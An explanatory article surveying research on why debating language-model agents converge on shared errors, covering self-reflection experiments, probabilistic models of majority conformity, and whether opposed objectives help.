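# Echo chambers in debate among language-model agents with a shared objective, and competing objectives as a remedy

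## How agents debate, and what it means for them to share an objective

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions and record of the conversation. Developers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes, and sometimes they do. But agents can also settle on a mistake they all made, and agree on it more strongly after the debate than before. One explanation is that the agents all pursue the same goal, which suggests giving them conflicting goals as a remedy.

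Suppose three copies of a model debate a school word problem that asks for a total of socks and dishes. The right answer is 180, but all three leave out 60 dishes that belong to a character called Jack and get 120. Each copy then reads the others' working, sees its own answer there and confirms it, and the next round goes the same way. Since no copy has counted Jack's dishes, none can point out the mistake, and all three vote for 120 at the end.

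### The standard procedure and its variants

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard debate procedure, mainly using three copies of one model and two rounds. Each agent first answers alone and writes out its reasoning. Copies of one model differ at this stage only because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. The software then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's next prompt, with an instruction to update its own answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses nearly the same instruction, which is to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine its own solution and theirs, and answer again. If the responses are too long to fit in the prompt, another call to the model summarizes them. All agents revise at the same time, using the previous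 round's answers. After the last round, a program counts the answers and returns the most common one.

That request includes no instruction to agree or to win, so any tendency to agree must come from something else, such as the models' training or seeing two other answers that match.

Debate variants differ mostly in which agents see which others' answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the links between agents as a graph. In decentralized debate, every agent sees every other agent's last answer. Sparse debate removes some of the links, which saves computation. In centralized debate, one agent collects the others' responses and writes the updated answer for the round.

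Reducing the number of peers each agent reads appears to do little to keep agents independent. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and let each copy read two, four or nine of its peers. On GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems rewritten with unusually large numbers, agents adopted the most common peer answer 69.4% of the time when they read two peers and 73.4% when they read nine.

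In another variant, a judge reads the exchange and picks the answer instead of the debaters. The judge may be a person or another model. Researchers first proposed debate in this form, as a way for people to supervise AI systems with greater knowledge than their own.

### Why a majority vote needs independent errors

A debate without discussion is a majority vote, in which several agents each answer once, independently, and the most common answer wins. Choi and colleagues treat this as a debate with zero rounds, which makes it the natural baseline for measuring any benefit of discussion beyond that of voting alone.

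The counting can do a good deal. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is somewhat more accurate than any one of them, and its accuracy keeps rising as more agents are added. If all five always err together, the vote is still right only 60% of the time, so the other four agents add no accuracy.

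Copies of a single model fall somewhere between these cases. Each copy samples its answer separately, so errors on any given question are independent, but errors are correlated across questions because the same questions are hard for every copy. Suppose every copy is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so the average is still 60%. A vote among five copies is right on about 99% of the easy half and only 16% of the hard half. Its overall accuracy is just under 58%, which is worse than asking one copy. Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is the most likely one, even with a probability well below one half, a large enough vote will almost surely select it. By the same reasoning, if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding copies makes the wrong result more certain.

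Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much independence is left after agents talk. They scored each of three agents as right or wrong on every question, estimated the correlation ρ between those scores, and computed

n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

which is the number of independent voters that the three agents are worth. With ρ = 0 the answer is three, with ρ = 0.5 it is one and a half, and with ρ = 1 it is one. They tested three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, and looked at questions on which the first answers had differed. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters. In a control condition the same agents reconsidered their answers for twelve rounds without seeing anyone else's, and they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Even copies that never communicate fall short of three.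 Debate removes nearly all of the independence they have left, so a vote taken at the end counts roughly one opinion three times.

### Three things that agents may share

In the socks-and-dishes example, the three copies run on the same model, have only the question as a source of facts, and share the task of getting the answer right. Any of these similarities could produce an echo, so the failure is hard to diagnose.

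Agents that run on the same model share its blind spots. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much different models could add to one another. They took pairs of models that were checking text for errors and estimated that a perfect referee, siding with the correct model whenever the two disagreed, would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's mistakes, depending on the pair and the task. No real debate has such a referee, so these figures are upper limits, but they show that a different model often has something to contribute where a second copy of the same model might not.

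Agents share evidence when they all read the same material. In the standard procedure they read only the question, so the only new thing they can learn from each other is a line of reasoning. Other designs give each agent a different document, or let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, which is called information asymmetry. A message can then contain a fact that the receiver could not have worked out.

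A shared objective is the same aim given to every agent, such as finding the right answer together or reaching agreement. Chen and colleagues define the objective of consensus-seeking debate as the probability that the two debaters end up with the same answer, so two agents that agree on 120 succeed completely whether or not 120 is correct. Objectives are opposed when one agent's success is the other's failure, as when two debaters must defend contrary answers and only one can persuade the judge. Chen and colleagues add a collaborative form, in which the debaters share the aim of giving the judge true information that it lacks. This is also a shared objective, so a flaw found in consensus-seeking debate may not apply to shared objectives in general.

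### Three senses of "objective"

The word "objective" covers three different things in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An agent's objective can be an instruction in its prompt, such as "convince the judge" or "work toward a common answer". It can also be a scoring rule, which is how the experimenter computes success, for instance by checking the final vote against an answer key or recording which side the judge chose. A scoring rule cannot influence what the agents do if nobody tells them about it and it does not affect how developers train or select them. Finally, the objective can be a training reward, which is the only one of the three that changes the model itself. The reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more frequent.

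Most experiments on debate change only the prompt. Chen and colleagues define three kinds of incentive with exact utility functions, but they implement them by telling the debaters what to aim for, so a debater gains nothing by winning.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether describing a payoff in the prompt changes how agents debate. They told each agent that it would receive one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize its total. They took the idea from survey research, where paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. The agents did not become noticeably less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they did so more often. This result does not show that incentives for accuracy fail in general, because the survey respondents received money while the models only received a sentence about points. Similarly,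 if debaters argue harder after a prompt tells them to win, they have followed an instruction, and it remains open how they would behave after training that rewarded winning.

Training may also give agents a shared leaning toward agreement that no prompt gave them. Developers tune nearly all the models in these experiments on human preferences before any debate begins. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the conformity they saw to this tuning, which they think rewards agreeable answers. Conformity here means changing an answer because others hold a different one, regardless of the others' reasons. Their experiment cannot confirm that tuning is the cause, because all three of their models had been tuned this way and they had no untuned model for comparison.

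### Telling degeneration from honest convergence

Echo-chamber degeneration occurs when discussion strengthens agents' agreement on an error they share and removes correct dissent. A lone model can get stuck in a similar way when it reflects on an answer it is already confident in, which researchers call degeneration of thought. Rising agreement alone is not evidence of an echo chamber, because agents that correct one another also end up agreeing. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish messages that correct the receiver's mistake from messages that reinforce a mistake several agents already share. To tell them apart, they run the receiving agent with and without the message and compare how strongly it favors the right and the wrong answer. Both effects occur in the same system. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, 5.7% of messages corrected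 an answer and 1.2% made a correct answer wrong.

The most direct group-level measure is wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all agents give the same incorrect answer. Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of debate raised it by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with agents that reconsidered alone. In two of the three models, accuracy also rose by about one point over a vote on the agents' first answers, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden the increase in wrong unanimity.

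Researchers can also track how often individual agents abandon correct answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna define the vulnerability rate as the chance that an agent with a right answer switches to a wrong one, and the recovery rate as the chance of the opposite switch. A higher rate doesn't always mean more switches, because the two rates apply to groups that can differ in size. If 80 of 100 agents start out right, a 10% vulnerability rate loses eight correct answers and a 30% recovery rate gains six.

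Loss of variety is harder to measure. The share of agents behind the most common answer is a rough measure. On a set of difficult exam questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.1% agreement after debate and 81.7% after revising alone, yet the debating teams were right less often, 60.7% of the time against 66.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report an oracle gap, which is how often at least one agent in the team has the right answer minus how often the vote picks it. A large gap means that the vote often misses a right answer that some agent has. A small gap in the final round is ambiguous on its own, because there is also no gap when every agent who had the right answer has been persuaded to drop it.

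All of these measures need a comparison with agents that revise without seeing their peers, since agents change some answers on a second look anyway. The measures also record only what agents state, which may differ from what they compute. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer. When agents gave in, their internal activations often still encoded the intermediate fact that had led to their original answer. This doesn't establish that the agents privately believed that answer, because a model can work out the fact from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. Still, agents can agree less than their unanimous statements suggest.

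It is also hard to tell whether an agent changed its answer because of its peers' reasoning or because it was outnumbered. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' responses, before they could write any reasoning of their own. In one model, 65.4% of the answer changes that debate produced were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes made by agents revising alone. This looks like deference, but in the same model the peers' reasoning influenced the agent about twice as much as their bare answers did. When three-agent groups began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. This is honest convergence if the majority was right and degeneration if it was wrong.

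### Two claims about objectives

The case for competing objectives rests on two claims. The first is that agents degenerate into an echo chamber because they share an objective, and the second is that opposed objectives reduce this degeneration. Either claim could be true without the other. Prompting agents to disagree might break up false agreement that arose because they share a model. Or a shared objective might do harm, but opposed objectives might only replace that harm with a different one, such as skilled argument for wrong answers.

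A clean test of either claim would hold the model and the evidence fixed, change only the objective, and compare how often the agents agree on a wrong answer and how often they abandon a correct one. The standard procedure can't isolate the effect of the objective because its agents share the model, the evidence and the objective. If one of the three copies in the example were instructed to attack the answer of 120, it would have a reason to recheck the sum. Whether it then found Jack's 60 dishes or only raised a cleverer objection to a different line would depend on which errors the model can detect.

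## Self-reflection experiments: why a model keeps its first answer

In self-reflection, the simplest case of an echo chamber, one model answers a question, gets its own answer back with a request to check it, and answers again. The same model writes and critiques the answer, with the same evidence and objective, and it has no peers to defer to. So if it keeps a wrong answer, conformity to peers isn't the reason.

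### Degeneration of thought

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, named this failure degeneration of thought: once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it yields no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They propose three causes, drawing on writing about human reflection. First, the model may have picked up biases from its training text that distort how it interprets the problem. Second, it may be rigid and so resist changing its answer, although this describes the behavior more than it explains it. Third, it gets no outside feedback.

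One of their puzzles shows how a careful check can miss a mistake. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it is back where it started. How many times does A turn? Most people say three, because if A has radius r, the edge of B is 6πr long and the edge of A is 2πr long. But a rolling circle turns once for every 2πr that its center travels, and the center of A travels around a circle of radius 3r + r = 4r. That path is 8πr long, so A turns four times.

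In the example Liang and colleagues give, the model answered three. When asked to reflect, it confirmed that it had understood the problem, used the right formula for a circumference and calculated correctly, and it answered three again. The formula and the division are correct, but the model used the wrong distance, and rechecking the division cannot reveal that mistake.

### A debater told to disagree

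Liang and colleagues had a second copy of the model criticize the first copy's answer. The first copy is the affirmative debater. The second, the negative debater, is told in its prompt that it disagrees with the affirmative side's points and is asked for its reasons and its own answer. The two take turns, and each reads the whole debate so far. A third copy judges the debate. It ends the debate as soon as it finds a correct solution, and if it has found none after three rounds, it extracts an answer from the record. In the circle puzzle, the negative debater objected that A makes an extra turn by traveling around B, and the judge settled on four.

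Liang and colleagues call this arrangement "tit for tat", but the debaters had opposed roles and a shared objective, and neither gained anything if the other failed. Their common instructions said that they need not fully agree, because "our objective is to find the correct answer".

To show the degeneration directly, Liang and colleagues forced both methods to run for five rounds and marked by hand whether each round contradicted the one before. The self-reflecting model rarely contradicted itself, while the debaters often contradicted each other. The comparison is weak because one of the debaters had been told to disagree.

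To measure accuracy, Liang and colleagues collected 200 arithmetic questions that, like the circle puzzle, have a tempting wrong answer. They tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, and used the stronger GPT-4 as a reference.

| Method | Right answers out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 52 | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with self-reflection | 55 | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step | 56 | 28.0% |
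| GPT-3.5 with majority vote | 59 | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with debate | 74 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 102 | 51.0% |

Self-reflection produced almost no net improvement, while debate answered 15 more questions correctly than the majority vote. On ordinary school word problems, which are not designed to mislead, debate had a smaller advantage over self-reflection, scoring 73.8% against 70.8%.

Liang and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied when models translated Chinese sentences that invite an overly literal English translation. Their diversity score is 100 minus a measure of the overlap in wording between two translations. For self-reflection they compared the model's first translation with its current one, and for debate they compared the two debaters' translations. Self-reflection scored 19.3 and debate 49.7. The share of translations that violated common sense differed much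 less, at 29.0% for self-reflection and 24.8% for debate. A debater told to disagree will word its translation differently whether or not the original was wrong, so a good part of the extra diversity comes from that instruction.

### How much of the gain came from opposition

The debate differed from self-reflection by adding an instruction to disagree, a second speaker, a judge and more generated text. Any of these could have produced the additional right answers. The judge, for example, might help simply by choosing between two candidate answers. The debate generated about 2.5 times as much text as a single step-by-step answer, while self-reflection generated 1.8 times as much. To credit the gain to opposition, researchers would need to compare the debate with a version that has the same judge and the same number of calls but no instruction to disagree.

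Liang and colleagues came closest to this in a further test on translation. They kept the two debaters and the judge and changed only the instructions the debaters shared, using four wordings that ranged from requiring agreement on every point to requiring disagreement on every point. Good translations needed some encouragement to disagree. But when disagreement was required on every point, the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time and the translations were worse than with a moderate level. They speculate that constant disagreement polarizes the debate and makes it about winning. A simpler explanation is that if a debater objects to everything, its objections don't help identify which answers are wrong.

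The four wordings don't form an even scale. The default only makes full agreement optional, while the wording ranked just below it calls for disagreement through most of the debate, which sounds like a stronger demand. The test suggests that forcing agents to agree is harmful, but it is weaker evidence about how much opposition is best.

Adding rounds or debaters did not help either. When Liang and colleagues made the judge decide after a fixed number of rounds, translation quality was highest after the first round. Increasing the number of debaters from two to four lowered the human rating from 3.69 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. They attributed this drop to the models' difficulty with long texts.

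These results are from 2023, on models far weaker than current ones. Even then, GPT-4 answering alone beat GPT-3.5 with debate by 14 percentage points. Researchers have since compared the same design with other kinds of debate.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) examined the problem of extra attempts in small programming models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more tries. In one condition, it saw only the original task again. In the others, it also saw its failed program with only a notice of failure, with the test results, or with the test results and a request to reflect on them first.

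At 1.5 billion parameters, test feedback raised the success rate by 12.2 points over a single try, but fresh tries raised it by 6.1 points more than feedback did. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Asking for reflection reduced this repetition somewhat but required several times as much text. At 7 billion parameters the methods tied, apparently because a better model's failed attempt is a better starting point. Verma also put solved programs for other tasks in the prompt, and they had no detectable effect, so the harm doesn't come from longer prompts in general.

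### Reflexion with one critic and with several

In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, a model attempts a task and an evaluator, such as a set of program tests, reports success or failure. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads all its notes so far before trying again. This is easier than pure self-reflection, because the model learns from outside that its answer was wrong.

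Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, repeated the Reflexion experiments and confirmed that the method helps. On 100 hard questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 went from 32 right answers to 44 over five trials. They also saw the failure that Liang and colleagues describe, in which the model's notes restate or defend its faulty reasoning. Its programs repeated the same off-by-one error from one attempt to the next. In one case, the task was to sum the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model's note redefined the task as doubling the difference between the elements, and the next program was further off than the first.

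Ozer and colleagues replaced the single critic with several copies of GPT-3.5 playing different characters, including a skeptic, a strict logician and a fact-checker. The critics diagnosed the failed attempt and debated for up to two rounds, and then a judge merged their views into one note. On the Wikipedia questions, this raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, success rose from 76.4% to 82.6%.

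The multi-agent version used roughly 300 to 400 model calls per task, about three times as many as ordinary Reflexion. Ozer and colleagues describe up to two retries per programming problem in this version and one in their replication of Reflexion, so the extra attempt may account for part of the 6.2-point gain. The critics had different instructions but shared the aim of finding the fault, and their debate ended in a consensus note. If anything, the result favors varied criticism under a shared objective.

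The loop also depends heavily on an accurate evaluator. On one question the model answered "Stone Brewing Co", and the scoring program marked it wrong because the expected answer was "Stone Brewing". The model then reflected on this supposed error, and in the fifth trial it was still searching when it ran out of actions.

### Whether newer models correct themselves

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working, including checks and second thoughts, before they answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 pieces of working on mathematics problems from each of eight such models, and located every point at which the model had reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the checks after the first answer left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Much of this is harmless, since the unchanged answers include right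 ones. Still, the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

A model with few mistakes left has little to gain from checking and a lot to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH,

where A is the initial accuracy and R and H are the recovery and vulnerability rates, here for a model revising alone. For a model that starts out 90% right and spoils 5% of its right answers, revision has to fix 45% of the wrong ones just to break even. At 50% initial accuracy, fixing 5% would be enough.

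Zhang tested 29 models with downloadable weights on three tasks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that gained 25.5 points in mathematics, changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Zhang also gave 11 models five different requests to revise the same initial answers to the reading questions. All five requests lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch produced both more corrections and more new errors, but the errors increased more. This is a problem for any remedy that presses a model to doubt itself, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will change both under pressure.

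On some tasks, right answers are easy to tell from wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Revision raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It changed no more than 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. But on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so Verma's objection applies to their gains too.

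Some evidence suggests that better models' errors are harder to correct. In Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy on school mathematics fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%), while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, fixed 45 of 168 (27%). Li suggests that stronger models no longer make calculation slips, and that their remaining errors are misreadings of the problem, as in the circle puzzle. The difference could be due to chance, since the stronger model made only 30 errors, and the error types come from the models' own classifications.

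Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues showing that in over 67% of such cases, the model generated explicit second thoughts before abandoning its approach.

The problem persists, though it is less uniform than the 2023 definition implies. Models in 2026 correct themselves where they can verify an answer, but elsewhere a second look often leaves errors in place or replaces one error with another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the strongest model in these studies, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

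### The pull of a model's own words

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) examined why a model might keep an answer that it could have recognized as wrong. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to choose again. They showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. In most trials, they also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model.

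Across all the trials, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the answer appeared as its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found the same asymmetry by inserting an identical error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared as their own. In reasoning models the gap was small and sometimes reversed. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which for models without reasoning training almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting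 it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap, without an opponent or a new objective.

Both findings give some support to using a second agent, even an identical one, because it reads the first agent's answer as somebody else's. They also suggest a risk in having that agent object. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer from it, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, while supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount. An opponent can therefore move a model away from a right first answer as easily as from a wrong one.

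Attributing the text to another author may not help models catch many of the mistakes they make unprompted. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. An identical copy would probably miss the rest too, even though it had not written them.

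## Mathematical models of debate among identical agents

If a second copy of a model misses the same mistakes as the first, its agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, but agents in a debate may still treat it as strong evidence. Two probabilistic models describe what happens when they do.

### Peer answers as evidence about a hidden concept

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) starts from an existing theory of how language models use examples in a prompt, in which a model infers a hidden concept from the text it reads and then writes whatever fits that concept. A concept can be anything that shapes the answer, such as a way of reading the question or a belief about a fact. In the socks-and-dishes problem, one concept includes Jack's dishes and leads to 180, while another leaves them out and leads to 120.

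Let x be the question, z₁ to zₙ the answers from the previous round, θ a concept and z the agent's next answer. The chance of writing z is a sum over all concepts. For each concept, it multiplies the chance of writing z under that concept by the chance that the agent infers the concept:

P(z | x, z₁…zₙ) = Σ P(z | θ, x, z₁…zₙ) × P(θ | x, z₁…zₙ).

Estornell and Liu assume that once an agent has inferred a concept, only the concept and the model's parameters affect what it writes. This reduces P(z | θ, x, z₁…zₙ) to P(z | θ). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each concept, which grows with how likely the concept makes the text that the agent has read. If the answers are independent of one another given the concept, their probabilities multiply, and the result is

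P(z | x, z₁…zₙ) ∝ Σ P(z | θ) × P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right side by a constant turns it into a probability. An agent working alone would weight each concept by P(θ) × P(x | θ), its prior plausibility times its fit with the question. Each peer answer multiplies that weight by one more factor. The reading agent's own parameters determine all these probabilities, so it judges a peer's answer by what it would itself expect under each concept.

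Suppose an agent that has read only the word problem gives the right concept nine times the weight of the wrong one, and that an answer of 120 is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Each answer of 120 that the agent then reads doubles the weight of the wrong concept relative to the right one.

| Answers of 120 that the agent reads | Weight of right concept : wrong concept | Probability of right concept |
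|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 : 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 9 : 16 | 36% |
| 10 | 9 : 1,024 | 0.9% |

Four repeated answers outweigh the question, although none of them adds a new fact. This arithmetic would be correct if the ten answers were independent. But if they all come from the same mistake, made by every copy of the model, they should count as one answer, and the odds should still be 9 to 2 in favor of the right concept.

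### What Estornell and Liu prove

Theorem 5.2 covers the limit of this process. Suppose m of the answers all point most strongly to the same concept θ′. As m grows, the relative probability of any two replies z and z* approaches

P(z | θ′) / P(z* | θ′).

The formula no longer contains the question x or the other agents' answers. Dividing every concept's weight by P(z′ | θ′)ᵐ, where z′ is the repeated answer, shows why. Each rival concept θ then has the factor (P(z′ | θ) / P(z′ | θ′))ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows because the fraction is below one. In the example above, the fraction is one half. Estornell and Liu call this effect the tyranny of the majority.

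Theorem 5.1 concerns n agents with identical parameters. Let θ′(t) be the concept that such an agent finds most likely after reading the answers of round t. Then

P(θ′(t) = θ′(t+1)) → 1 as n → ∞,

so with enough copies, another round almost never changes the leading concept. All the copies read the same answers with the same parameters and therefore favor the same concept. Their next answers form a large sample of what that concept produces, and the concept that best explains a large sample is the one that generated it. The published proof spells out only the agreement within a round. The step to the next round also requires different concepts to produce different patterns of answers.

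Both theorems hold whether the majority is right or wrong. They also describe limits, while most debates use three to six agents. How close a real debate comes to the limit depends on how strongly each answer favors one concept over another.

Theorem 5.4 deals with errors that agents share. An agent has a misconception about the true concept θ* if some wrong concept θ′ seems to fit the question better, P(x | θ′) > P(x | θ*), for more than half of the questions that θ* generates. If m of the n agents have the same misconception, the average chance of a right answer in the final round T,

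(1/n) Σ P(agent i is right in round T),

falls as m rises. The proof treats an agent with the misconception as an agent without it that has also read an extra message arguing for θ′. In one of Estornell and Liu's examples, several models face a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". They all connect the song with West Virginia, confuse that state with Virginia, and answer wrongly. The agents need not be copies of one model for this to happen. Developers train different models on much the same text, so adding another model may only add another agent with the same misconception.

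Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use the same formula to prove that debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers. This much more favorable result comes from different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that every question is more likely under the true concept than under any wrong one, which excludes misconceptions as Estornell and Liu define them. They also assume that at least one first answer points to the true concept and that answers are independent given the concept. They concede that independence may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Agents in a debate read one another's answers, so independence is doubtful from the first exchange onward.

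One right answer doesn't help much either. If one peer in the word problem answers 180, and that answer is twice as likely under the right concept, the odds of the right concept after ten answers of 120 rise only from 9 : 1,024 to 18 : 1,024. Hu and colleagues found that debate beat the vote in most of their experimental comparisons. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, debate did worse with two of four models, lowering accuracy from 76.6% to 72.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 81.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

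### Tests of echoing and of three remedies

To test how readily models echo a majority, Estornell and Liu wrote the previous round of debate themselves. They showed a model 11 responses, of which m argued for a chosen target answer and the rest for something else. The model became more likely to give the target as m rose. The target was the right answer minus 30 on arithmetic questions, and a false answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, so in those tests the models followed the majority into error. On the other two question sets the target was always "yes" or option A, which is sometimes correct. Every response included a justification, so the test cannot show whether the models deferred to the size of the majority or were persuaded by its several arguments.

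Estornell and Liu's three remedies edit the answers between rounds, before the agents read them:

- Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question.
- Diversity pruning keeps the answers that differ most from one another.
- Misconception refutation asks a model to list the errors in an answer and then to correct them with as few changes as possible.

The two pruning methods compare sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, because nobody can observe a concept directly. The full procedure applies the remedies in the order above to all answers given so far. Estornell and Liu tested it with six agents and ten rounds. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy of a single model, plain debate, and debate with all three remedies.

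| Team | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading) | MMLU (school subjects) | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GPT-3.5 | 80 / 84 / 85 | 73 / 74 / 79 | 61 / 63 / 69 | 53 / 88 / 93 |
| 6 Llama-3 | 76 / 78 / 78 | 67 / 70 / 75 | 53 / 55 / 55 | 25 / 33 / 48 |
| 6 Llama-2 | 67 / 68 / 73 | 41 / 47 / 52 | 47 / 52 / 55 | 11 / 13 / 19 |
| 6 Mistral | 80 / 82 / 85 | 66 / 65 / 66 | 48 / 51 / 53 | 13 / 19 / 18 |
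| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Llama-3 | – / 82 / 84 | – / 73 / 78 | – / 56 / 62 | – / 76 / 82 |
| 3 GPT-3.5, 3 Mistral | – / 83 / 87 | – / 69 / 72 | – / 52 / 56 | – / 56 / 68 |
| 3 Llama-3, 3 Mistral | – / 80 / 80 | – / 69 / 74 | – / 49 / 53 | – / 22 / 23 |

Plain debate among identical models beat a single model in 15 of 16 comparisons, although several of the gains are within the margin of error. So a tendency to echo the majority doesn't make debate useless, and it may even explain some of the improvement. GPT-3.5's wrong answers to a multiplication problem can be many different numbers, while its right answers are all the same, so an agent that adopts the most common answer will often correct itself. Estornell and Liu did not compare debate with a majority vote on the first answers, so we can't tell from their table whether discussion improved on such a vote.

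Each remedy was also tested alone. Diversity pruning, the one aimed most directly at echoing, gave lower accuracy than plain debate in 13 of 16 cases. With Mistral on MMLU, accuracy fell from 65% to 58%. Diversity pruning keeps unusual answers whether they are correct or mistaken. Misconception refutation alone beat plain debate in 11 of 16 cases. It prompts a search for errors but gives no agent an incentive to see another fail.

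### Beliefs as draws from an urn

Choi and colleagues use a simpler model that considers only how many agents give each answer. In effect, each agent has an urn of balls, with one color for each possible answer. The share of balls of a given color is both the agent's belief in that answer and its chance of giving it. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching color for every answer it has read. Formally, the ball counts are the weights of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and adding the balls is Bayesian updating.

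Let a be the number of balls for the right answer and A the total, so the belief in the right answer is p = a/A. The agent reads n answers, its own among them, and c of these are right. Its new belief is

p′ = (a + c) / (A + n).

Now assume that the agents whose answers it reads have an average belief of p, equal to its own. Each of them is right with a probability equal to its belief, so the expected number of right answers is np. Since a = pA,

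E[p′] = (a + np) / (A + n) = (pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The agents' belief in the right answer is a martingale, so its expected value stays the same however many rounds they debate.

For example, if five identical agents each have two balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, their belief in the right answer is 0.4. The expected number of right answers is therefore two, and the expected new belief is (2 + 2) / (5 + 5) = 0.4. The actual belief can move far in either direction.

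| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.7 |

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another, since they start with the same urn and add the same balls. It also holds when agents read only themselves, or when they split into separate groups of identical agents.

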